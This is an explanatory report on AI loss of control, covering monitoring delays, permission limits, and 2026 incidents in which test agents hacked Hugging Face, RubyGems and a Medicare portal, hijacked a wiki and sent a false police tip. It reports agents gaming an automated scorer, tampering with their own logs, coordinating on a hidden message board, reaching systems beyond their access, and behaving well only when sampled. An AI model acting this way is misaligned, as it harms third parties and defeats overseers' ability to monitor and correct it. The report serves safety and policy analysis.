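An operator who correctly decides to stop an agent may not stop all of it. Ending one session can leave other copies running, along with any scheduled jobs or sub-agents that the stopped copy started. The company in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis has a command to kill an instance of the agent, but staff can stop the whole agent only if they know about every instance. Barrett and colleagues add a more speculative possibility. Software normally checks that a command comes from an authorised person, and an agent pursuing its own goals might manipulate that check so that the real operator looks like an impostor. A more ordinary problem is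 that operators know they should stop the system but don't, because their revenue, services or reputations depend on it.

Missing records cause a different kind of failure, because an agent that misbehaves without leaving a trace looks the same as one that behaves well. Carlucci and colleagues found that published descriptions of monitoring exclude some categories of code, and they assume that human auditors examine only a minority of cases in depth. Such limits may be unavoidable given the volume, so the choice of what to record and read matters a great deal.

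Good records can also arrive too late. Carlucci and colleagues use a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent that acts every five seconds would take 360 actions. Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends, so a warning about a change to the company's code could arrive after a reviewer has accepted the change. Approval procedures add delay if the person who sees the problem has no authority to stop the agent.

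### An intelligence agency that monitors chats

Barrett and colleagues apply the method to a hypothetical case. An intelligence agency has legal access to the chats of people it suspects of planning terrorism, and it uses an AI agent to flag conversations about a planned bombing. The agent can consult the internet, news feeds and other intelligence to understand what people mean. An intelligence officer receives the flagged conversations, and the system records the rest.

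The controllers are the staff who oversee the system. They check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and compare the flags with what the agency learns about bomb threats from other sources. If something looks wrong, they can update the agent, tell it to watch for or ignore particular terms, add another round of screening, or take it out of service. The loss they want to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified.

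The paper lists ways for this to go wrong one at a time, but several could easily follow one another:

1. The agent performs well, and staff come to depend on it.
2. The suspects adopt new coded language. The agent misses more conversations, but the staff still picture it as it was when they tested it.
3. Staff check samples but miscalculate the error rate, so they change nothing.
4. The agency learns of the new language from another source and decides to update the agent. Testing and approval take time, and the agent keeps missing conversations while they go on.
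5. The update interacts with the agent's learned patterns in a way nobody predicted, and its overall accuracy falls.
6. A group uses the new language to plan a bombing, and no officer sees the conversation.

Even a correct calculation at the third step might not help much. If 5 of 50,000 unflagged conversations concern a real plot and staff read 100 at random, they have only about a 1% chance of reading any of the five.

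This sequence can occur even if the agent has no goals of its own. Barrett and colleagues also consider agents that do have goals, including one that predicts which conversations staff will sample and behaves well only in those. Disobedience is harder to handle when the agent has a good reason for it. For example, the controllers order an agent to flag every use of a certain term, but it doesn't, because the false alarms would overwhelm the officers. If the controllers force it to comply, they make a missed bombing more likely. Operators therefore need to find out why an agent disobeyed before they correct it, which may be difficult in the time they have.

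Leveson's work on accidents suggests that this sort of gradual decline is common. Organisations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, weaknesses accumulate, and eventually some event exposes several at once. An investigator who deals only with that event leaves the other weaknesses in place. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits of the controls themselves and a review whenever someone changes the system.

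Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar decline at their generic AI company. Managers grant exceptions to the permission rules, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the number of changes to review keeps growing. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but all of them respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and tiredness with false alarms. The controls therefore weaken together, which makes it less certain that one layer will catch what another misses. The researchers had no internal data, so they could not confirm that any company's controls have declined in this way.

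### Three levers outside the model

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research think the science isn't ready to support restricting models based on dangerous capabilities. Researchers have not agreed on which capabilities matter for loss of control or how much of each is too much, and they know even less about how capabilities combine. Stix and colleagues therefore propose to work on three things that a deployer can decide without settling those questions.

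**Deployment context** is where an organisation uses a system and what the system does there. A military system that transcribes archive documents is in a very different context from one that helps to select targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and complexity or lack of time would let the failure spread before anyone could intervene. Their list includes critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research itself. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

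**Affordances** are the means the system has of affecting the world, such as an internet connection, an email account or the ability to run code.

**Permissions** are what the system may do with those means. An agent might have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts, not to publish them. Stix and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege, an old computer security rule that gives a person or program only the access a task requires. In their example of an agent that manages an email inbox, they let it archive messages but not delete them, and suggest giving it a calendar that shows only which times are free.

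A permission can be much more specific than yes or no. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting which tools an agent can see, letting it use a tool only when the current step needs one, and restricting what it may do with the tool (for example, whom it may pay and how much), how much data the tool returns, and how much authority a sub-agent inherits.

### An agent in a power utility

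Utilities are a useful test because the stakes vary so much between jobs. A scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the 12 whose costs Stix and colleagues estimated for their severity scale, illustrates the dangerous end. In it, US utilities hand much of the control of the grid to AI systems that turn out to have the wrong target. The systems impose longer and more frequent blackouts to keep supply and demand in balance, and some eventually block human intervention.

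To estimate the cost of this, Stix and colleagues assumed that 5–15% of electricity demand in the EU and the US would go unmet for three months. The low end is about 82 million megawatt-hours at $10,000 each, or $0.82 trillion. The high end is about 246 million megawatt-hours at $15,000 each, or $3.69 trillion. The average is roughly $2.26 trillion, but it depends almost entirely on how bad one assumes the blackouts would be.

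CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate describe a much safer use of AI in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, their guidance on the computers that run physical equipment. In a fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance, and the main risk is that it replaces equipment too early. The agencies expect operators to use language models mostly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the industrial side, and say that the models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

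Suppose a utility gives the generator job to an agent, which reads a copy of the sensor history, predicts which generators need work and drafts the work orders. The table shows one way to apply the three levers, and which control-loop failures each would reduce.

| Failure in the loop | Deployment context: maintenance planning, not grid control | Affordances: a read-only copy of the data, through one gateway | Permissions: drafting, not ordering |
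|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | A bad forecast wastes money or misses a fault, but does not itself switch off power | The agent cannot reach the grid controls | An engineer checks each order |
| Wrong picture of the agent | Engineers can compare forecasts with inspections | Staff have fewer connections to keep track of | Little direct effect |
| Stop command misses a copy | The generators run without the agent | Closing the gateway cuts off every copy | The agent may not start other agents |
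| Missing records | Little direct effect | The gateway logs every request | The agent may not alter the logs |
| Feedback comes too late | Staff have days to react, not seconds | Little direct effect | Orders wait until a person has looked |

Limiting the context in which an AI system is used probably helps most here, because it gives people time to respond and limits the damage in the meantime. Limits on deployment do less to keep people from misunderstanding what is happening. A forecast can become less accurate as conditions at the plant change, and engineers who rely on it may miss a fault that the AI missed, or lose the skills to manage without it. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate suggest training staff to check the AI's output by other means, such as voltage or vibration readings and their own senses.

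A utility could also grant several permissions that are individually harmless but dangerous together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes the general case of an agent that cannot access sensitive data but can approve access for others. At the utility, an agent with no connection to the grid controls might approve contractors' remote logins to those controls. A reviewer who checked only what the agent itself could reach would miss this risk.

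### How a society could become vulnerable

Stix and colleagues are concerned that as capable systems spread through many critical services, society could enter a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could acquire by itself, enough capability, access and authority to cause a serious loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People could bring this about by giving systems more and more access, or a sufficiently advanced system could do so by exploiting security weaknesses to extend its own access. In either case, society could be vulnerable for years without an incident.

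Stix and colleagues expect a state of vulnerability to arise because AI systems are becoming more capable, and a more capable system is more profitable to connect to important things. An organisation that holds back may lose out to competitors that don't. Once a system has this access, only a malfunction is needed for loss of control. That might be misalignment, where the system pursues goals its developers never intended, or an ordinary fault. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could guarantee in advance that a complex system would never have an ordinary fault. Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control.

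A lot depends on "eventually". If the chance of a disaster is p each year and doesn't change, the chance of at least one in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance over 50 years is about 40% if p is 1%, and about 0.5% if p is 0.01%. Stix and colleagues do not estimate p, and their argument would hold for either value over a long enough period. Their conclusion also depends partly on their definition, which counts a society as vulnerable only if a malfunction would be enough to cause loss of control. Most malfunctions in a power company or hospital would not be enough, provided staff could isolate the system and carry on by hand.

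Still, p changes whenever an organisation installs a new model or gives a model wider access, and nobody is in a good position to measure the change. The argument seems more convincing as a reason to keep p low than as a prediction. Stix and colleagues' advice fits this reading. They recommend avoiding or delaying the state of vulnerability and, if it comes anyway, using testing, monitoring and emergency plans to keep a malfunction from turning into a disaster.

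### The case for limits now

Security agencies already recommend fairly strict limits. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued with the US National Security Agency and other partners, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The guidance warns that the combined risks become harder "to predict, observe, and contain" as organisations give agents more authority (quoted in ASIS International's *Agentic AI safety guidance*). But HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* reports that critical infrastructure and defence organisations increasingly use agents to support mission-critical systems. Many of those uses seem unlikely to count as low-risk.

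Limits can help even when nobody knows why an agent might misbehave. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested a system that determines an agent's permissions separately for each task. Companies never did this for human staff because it was too much work, but an agent's task arrives as text that software can read. The paper concludes that the approach is feasible, and that an agent, however capable, cannot misuse a credential that was never issued. That is true, but a capable agent might find another way into the same system.

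Limits on deployment are also easier to impose early. A utility that refuses an agent access to the grid today loses some possible savings. Withdrawing that access in five years might require rebuilding a control room and retraining its staff, which would give the operators strong reasons to delay. Waiting would make it much more likely that people know they should shut a system down but depend on it too much to do so, as in Barrett and colleagues' scenario.

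Commercial pressure favors giving agents broad access. Customers value agents because they can handle tasks nobody planned for, which tempts developers to supply a wide range of tools and credentials from the start, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) finds that an agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them. Tight limits also have drawbacks, including interruptions and wrongly blocked work. The problem of excessive permissions predates AI. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub.

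### Permissions that widen a little at a time

A company may set strict limits at launch, then loosen them by granting an agent one more permission each time it gets stuck. A year later, the agent may have access that nobody would have approved in a single request. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of Stix and colleagues' work, acknowledges that such pressures could make the three levers less effective over time.

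Some evidence suggests that approval prompts are a weak barrier. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But the paper also observes that approval decisions rarely take account of which permissions the agent already holds or how often it has asked, and a person would need to consider both to notice its access gradually widening. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that frequent prompts tire users and lead them to grant too much. In the commercial products it reviewed, the only alternative was often approval by another AI model, over which users might have little control.

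Agents themselves can also take or grant more access than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* also cites tests across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that agents operating mobile phones granted excessive permissions when ordinary pop-ups appeared, with no attacker involved. The results varied considerably between models.

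One remedy is to make permissions expire, so that an agent's access doesn't accumulate by default. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authority that an agent never needed from authority that it needed once and kept, and calls the second kind privilege creep. A careful review at launch can catch the first kind but not the second, because the permission was justified when someone granted it. If access ends with the task, the agent has to request it again for the next one. This means more approval requests, so it would work best where software can calculate the permissions for each task and people need to approve only the unusual ones.

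GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports Australian advice to increase agents' autonomy in cyber defence only as confidence and assurance mature. This is sensible if the confidence comes from tests and audits rather than from a year without accidents, which may only have been luck. Barrett and colleagues warn that organisations and governments may relax safeguards because they take a lack of accidents as proof that they never needed them.

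Somebody also needs the authority to take away an agent's permissions. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed published safety frameworks and related documents and found a named role that could expand an agent's deployment, but none that could reduce it. They also couldn't tell who was responsible for keeping the access rules up to date. Companies may well have people in these roles without mentioning them, but outsiders can't check.

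A regulator could ask who they are. It could also ask for the number and age of a company's permission exceptions, which Carlucci and colleagues suggest as evidence for auditors, along with the time between an alert and an intervention. They propose publishing only aggregate or redacted figures and giving the details to a designated auditor in confidence, since a full list of exceptions would help an attacker. Current AI rules do not generally require companies to disclose such figures. If the number of exceptions rose every quarter and old ones were never withdrawn, a regulator would see that limits were weakening even if the company had no incident to report.

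## The incidents of 2026 and how each was discovered

A company that reports no incidents may have failed to notice them. In 2026 several AI developers took weeks or months to discover that their agents had acted on other organisations' computers. In one case, the developer found out after the victim had gone public.

To show the delay at each stage, the table gives four dates for each incident: when it happened, when the company noticed it, when the company told those affected or a government, and when the public learned of it. A dash means that the accounts discussed below give no date.

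| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told those affected or a government | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems (OpenAI, according to outside researchers) | 11 May | – | Apparently not before September | 12 May for the attack, 11 September for OpenAI's apparent role |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | May and June | Undisclosed | Reported to the EU on an undisclosed date | 4 September |
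| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | – | – | By 11 October |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 8–13 July | Alert on 19 July, cause found on 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July for the breach, 21 July for OpenAI's role |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |
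| Three companies (Google) | – | – | – | Nearly two months later |

Only three incidents have dates complete enough to calculate every delay. These figures count from the first day of the event:

| Incident | Until the company noticed | From noticing to telling those affected | Until the public knew who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 days | At most 2 days | 13 days |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | At most 97 days |
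| Philadelphia | About 10 weeks | One or two weeks | 83 days |

In all three, detection seems to have taken more than half of the total time. If OpenAI had written to Australia on 12 August, the government would still have waited 54 days, rather than the actual 83. Some of the other incidents took longer to surface. Nobody publicly linked OpenAI to the attack on RubyGems for 123 days, and the first visa application was discovered more than four months after an agent filed it.

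### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, a few of them so hard that their makers suspected they had no solution. The models were an internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) takes the sequence of events from OpenAI's technical report. The main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, staff found evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

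The alert therefore came six days after the peak of the attack and three days after the victim's announcement. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some signals could have led it to respond earlier. Its records apparently contained at least some of the evidence, but neither a monitor nor a person raised the alarm soon enough.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The organisations identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

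According to METR and Redwood, the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems in the intended way, but they expected the automated scorer to catch them. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. They also put a lot of effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions. They did this to deceive the scorer, but human investigators depend on the same kind of record.

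About 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%. OpenAI concluded that its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time to spend on it. If this is true of agents elsewhere, companies can roughly predict which tests need the closest supervision.

### The German wiki and RubyGems

OpenAI's agents had been leaving traces on other people's websites since May, including on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits in May and June, which went undetected until late August. The agents used the wiki to share tips on how to cheat in OpenAI's evaluations, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026).

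Two outside researchers found the edits by searching the open web, and no monitoring system revealed them (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*). Reuters published the story on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards and said that such incidents called for more transparency (The Star, 2026, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

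It is unclear when OpenAI first knew about the wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which doesn't fully answer the allegation about executives, and did not say when it had learned of the incident. It argued that the case resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for reporting them. US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when. Without knowing when OpenAI learned of the incident or when the Commission received the report, outsiders can't tell whether the company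 noticed the incident late or delayed disclosing it.

RubyGems, a public repository where programmers share code written in the Ruby language, noticed the attack on it almost at once. The attack began on 11 May, according to *RubyGems Open Source Supply Chain Security and OpenAI* (Rietta, 2026). On 12 May, a member of the repository's security team announced that they had been dealing with a major attack for hours and had paused new sign-ups. But RubyGems could see only that somebody was uploading malicious packages. Nobody said publicly whose agents might have done it until September.

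Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, reports that three researchers who had also worked on the wiki report noticed that many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details, that the code looked as if an AI model had written it, and that the packages were retrieving files similar to those the wiki agents had sought. Willison finds the similarity between the files the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. The names are weaker evidence because anyone could have added "oai" to them. Some of the agents were apparently gathering public documents from British government websites. They also tried to steal users' access keys, but it's not clear whether they succeeded.

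Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI responded that the tasks it had assigned were benign. That is quite possible, but Rietta objects that OpenAI's lack of intent does little to show that its agents did no harm. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that OpenAI was still investigating on 15 September.

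The researchers said OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its role before they published. Willison sees two explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its logs after two similar incidents, or it had found the attack and chosen not to tell RubyGems. A third possibility is that OpenAI was searching its old records and had not yet reached this case.

### The Medicare portal and its paper trail

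After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for other affected organisations and found the breach of the Medicare portal. Without the attack, the company might never have looked. The quotation is from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

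OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it gained access to non-public parts of the portal and kept looking there. The review also found activity on the websites of two state bodies and of Australia's national health statistics institute, though not all of it involved restricted material. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company as saying it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

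The government was also slow to respond once OpenAI had emailed it. The email arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September in an inbox for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. It took nine days from the email for the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute to hear of the breach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that by 24 September the government had made the breach public and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticised OpenAI's response.

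OpenAI's account of the breach also changed. In the September email, it said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). The later statement that Gibson quotes listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Even after a month's investigation, OpenAI's first notice was wrong about something a security team would urgently want to know. This is a fairly good argument for having companies give notice early, label it as preliminary and correct it later.

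OpenAI's public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), called the June breach of an Australian government website "a new kind of cyber incident". The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and reports that OpenAI also promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response task force.

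### Incidents without a break-in

In Anthropic's two incidents, its agents filled in forms that anybody can use and did not break into any system. On 18 July a model submitted an invented tip about an unsolved killing to a website run for the Philadelphia police. The date comes from a local television report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model was taking a test that involved interacting with randomly chosen websites, and that it presented itself as someone who might know about the case. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed its model had sent the tip.

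US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. The tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources, but a more plausible one might have sent detectives after an innocent person, and for ten weeks nobody could have warned the detectives.

In a similar case, agents under test sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's live website after practice versions failed to load (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). They sent one in May and 19 in August, and the department had not processed any of them when the problem was discovered. The gap suggests that either nobody noticed the first application or nobody acted on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since changed how it runs its evaluations.

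Monitors designed to catch hacking are poorly suited to incidents like these, because a submitted form looks like normal traffic on both the sender's network and the recipient's. The only sign of trouble is that the content is false or that the agent was supposed to be practising, and software would need information about the task to detect either.

Much less information is available about Google's incident. Fischer and Presta do not name the three companies that Gemini hacked or give the dates of the outside laboratory's test, so it is unclear whether Google or the laboratory noticed first, or how long the three companies waited to be told.

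### Testing, training and ordinary use

None of these incidents clearly happened in ordinary use. The Hugging Face attack and the German wiki edits occurred during OpenAI's internal evaluations, and the Medicare breach during what the company calls internal training and evaluation. Anthropic's two incidents and Google's occurred in tests. The setting of the RubyGems incident is unconfirmed, but OpenAI's reference to assigned tasks and the resemblance to the wiki case make training or testing likely. Strictly speaking, the best-known incidents of 2026 are therefore not failures of deployed systems, even though they affected real people and websites.

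There are at least two possible explanations for this. OpenAI ran the models in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases without the full safeguards of its public products, so customers may be using safer systems. Developers can also search their own test records after the fact, as OpenAI did in August. Nobody can see as much of what agents do across thousands of customers' computers, so a developer might never learn of a similar incident there.

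The known cases from deployed products are mostly smaller and are discovered differently. The agent that removed another customer from a waiting list and the coding system that wiped a company's production database were both in ordinary use. In such cases, the person who gave the instruction often notices quickly, because the damage is to their own work or they can see what the agent did. Many post about it online, where the Loss of Control Observatory finds its cases. However, these cases can't be used to calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks agents carried out and how many users never made their complaints public.

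Incidents can be detected quickly, at least in a test. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute caught its agents while its test was still running. The institute controlled the system the agents were working on, and it had people watching its network who could act on what they saw. Few companies that buy an agent would have both that control and that monitoring.

### What laboratory studies had established

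Researchers had been running experiments to look for the elements of loss of control for several years before these incidents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, reviews 19 of those studies and assesses how much their results can be trusted. It treats control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does.

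The reviewers identified eight properties that recur in written arguments about how loss of control might happen. They then looked for experiments on each property and rated every study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to, such as deception rather than a memorised pattern. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property. External validity is whether the result would carry over to real use.

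Three of the reviewers separately scored each study as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on each kind of validity, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" score makes a study's evidence speculative. Mostly cautionary scores make the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the result supports it, and mostly reasonable scores make it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The reviewers then weighed the studies of each property against one another.

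| Property | What it means | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Acting independently, with plans and tools, in pursuit of goals | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that gave good results in training but differs from the intended one | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | Weakly plausible |
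| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flaw in how a system is scored | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting being shut down | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing about itself and its circumstances, and using that knowledge | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs in order to achieve something | Weakly plausible |

The overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability. The reviewers didn't try to combine the eight properties into one risk because nobody has a tested model of how they interact.

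Strategic deception has the broadest support, with seven assessments, though it's often unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or following a pattern that the artificial set-up prompted. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. Situational awareness would be rated "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring.

No study achieved high external validity. The reviewers suspect this will be hard to fix for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape would give it a real chance to escape. They acknowledge that their choice of studies probably favours striking results, since experiments that find nothing attract less attention, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks. The scoring may also understate the evidence by discarding information. A study that finds worrying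 behaviour in a somewhat artificial setting can receive the same "speculative" label as one that finds nothing.

The review's main limitation is its age. Its search for studies ended in August 2025 and covered models available up to the middle of that year, so it includes none of the systems behind the incidents of 2026. Those incidents provide some of the evidence the experiments lacked. The reviewers wrote that nobody had confirmed reward hacking under natural conditions, but a year after their search ended, METR and Redwood described hundreds of agents attacking a real company to fool a scorer. The agents also paid attention to how the scorer would judge them, which seems to conflict with the review's finding on situational awareness, at least for newer models.

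Investigators can establish what happened in July, but not how often similar agents behave well or what would have happened with a different task. The Hugging Face attack is much stronger evidence of reward hacking than of self-preservation or replication. The reviewers advise regulators not to dismiss the risk, but also not to take resources from better-established ones. They recommend investing in more realistic tests and in incident reporting, but warn that reporting alone would not be enough because the worst failures might escape detection.

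### A warning shot or a security failure

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who worked on the METR and Redwood investigation, considers the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot. She presents this as her personal view and bases it on how fast the behaviour changed. Six months earlier, a typical published case of reward hacking involved one agent that altered a test or read a file it wasn't supposed to see. In July, over a thousand agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, worked together for days on projects that no single agent could have finished. Some accepted failing their own task to help the others. Cotra thinks the attack was more than halfway from those earlier cases to an AI takeover.

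She expects that another jump of that size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and in late August she thought leading systems would probably be capable of this within six months. Such an operation might draw in newer models and weaken the monitoring meant to find it, while the company handed more and more of its work to AI. Her most worrying point is that the next warning could be much less clear. The agents in July were trying to deceive an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Agents that did try to hide from people might leave nothing for a victim or an outside researcher to find.

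"More than halfway" is hard to assess because nobody has defined the scale, and the forecast extends a trend from very few data points. The forecast does include a date, around the end of February 2027, but a capability that nobody has seen in use may be difficult to confirm or rule out even then.

Other commentators see ordinary security failures. OpenAI ran highly capable models without its usual safeguards in an environment where they could reach the internet, and its monitoring failed to alert the staff in charge. None of these mistakes is specific to AI. Properly isolating the test would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do, and most of OpenAI's own remedies have been ordinary security measures, such as tighter network restrictions, blocking live internet access for some work, and broader monitoring. The visa applications fit this reading even better. Agents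 filled in real forms because the practice ones didn't load.

This view seems right about how the agents reached the outside world, but it doesn't explain why so many of them tried to deceive their scorer. It is also less reassuring about products. A company can disconnect a laboratory test from the internet, but people buy agents largely so that the agents can use websites and send messages. The repetition in May, June and July could mean either that the same weaknesses stayed open for months or that this behaviour now appears wherever agents get the opportunity.

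The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly for calm. They regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity, whose effects depend on how quickly people and institutions adopt it. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and organisations tend to demand evidence of reliability before handing over anything important. A system that interprets its instructions in destructive ways would probably cause trouble in minor jobs first, and so never be given major ones. On this view, the incidents of 2026 could be the early trouble that lets people adjust. The damage was limited, most of the companies changed their practices, and at least one government is preparing new legislation.

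The argument is strongest for hospitals, banks and power grids, where someone has to decide to give an agent access, and weaker for AI developers, who adopt their own systems first and fastest. OpenAI's research prototype had no customers when it led the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra's scenario also begins inside a developer, so slow adoption elsewhere would protect the rest of society only while the developer could still find and remove the problem.

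Evidence from the next year or so could help decide between these views. The security explanation will look much stronger if better isolation and monitoring stop such behaviour, but if agents in well-isolated tests keep trying to reach outside systems or alter their own records, Cotra's concern will be harder to dismiss. However, an attempt that fails inside a company's own network leaves no victim and no trace on the open web, so outsiders would learn of it only if the company disclosed it.

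## Detecting rare misbehaviour in large volumes of activity

A company can't disclose misbehaviour it never noticed, and misbehaviour is hard to notice because nearly everything the company's AI agents do is harmless. One way to look for it is anomaly detection, which means searching records for activity that departs from an expected pattern. Security teams have long used anomaly detection to find intruders on computer networks, and AI developers use similar methods to monitor their own agents.

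Japan AISI's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) advises organisations to assume that AI incidents will happen, and so to invest in detecting them as well as preventing them. It also warns that an organisation that can stop its AI system but can't see what went wrong may shut down far more than it needs to.

### From a log to an alarm

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle customers' refund requests. The software around the agent logs each session, meaning one run of the agent from the start to the end of a task. A useful log would include the model's version, its instructions, the permissions it held, every tool it used, what each tool returned, and the time of each step.

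UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) lists four things that overseers can watch: the calculations inside a model, the reasoning it writes out as it works, its actions in the outside world, and its messages to other agents. The bank would have much less to watch, because it usually can't see inside a model it has bought and may not see the full reasoning either. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that in May OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default.

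The bank next has to describe normal activity. It might find that refunds average $40, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of $15. A refund of $130 would then be six standard deviations above the average, since (130 − 40) ÷ 15 = 6. The bank could do the same for the number of refunds in a session or the number of customer records the agent opens. It would need separate baselines for agents that do other work, because a coding agent may reasonably open hundreds of files in an hour.

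A monitor then checks each session. Most monitors use one of three methods, or a combination of them:

| Method | On the refund agent | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Flag any refund over $500 | Fast, cheap and easy for an auditor to check | Covers only what somebody thought to forbid |
| Statistical outliers | Flag refunds of unusual size or number | Can catch problems nobody anticipated | Flags rare but legitimate work, and misses harm that looks ordinary |
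| AI monitors | Have a model read the session and rate how suspicious it looks | Can consider context, such as whether the customer asked for a refund at all | Slower and more expensive, with errors that are hard to predict |

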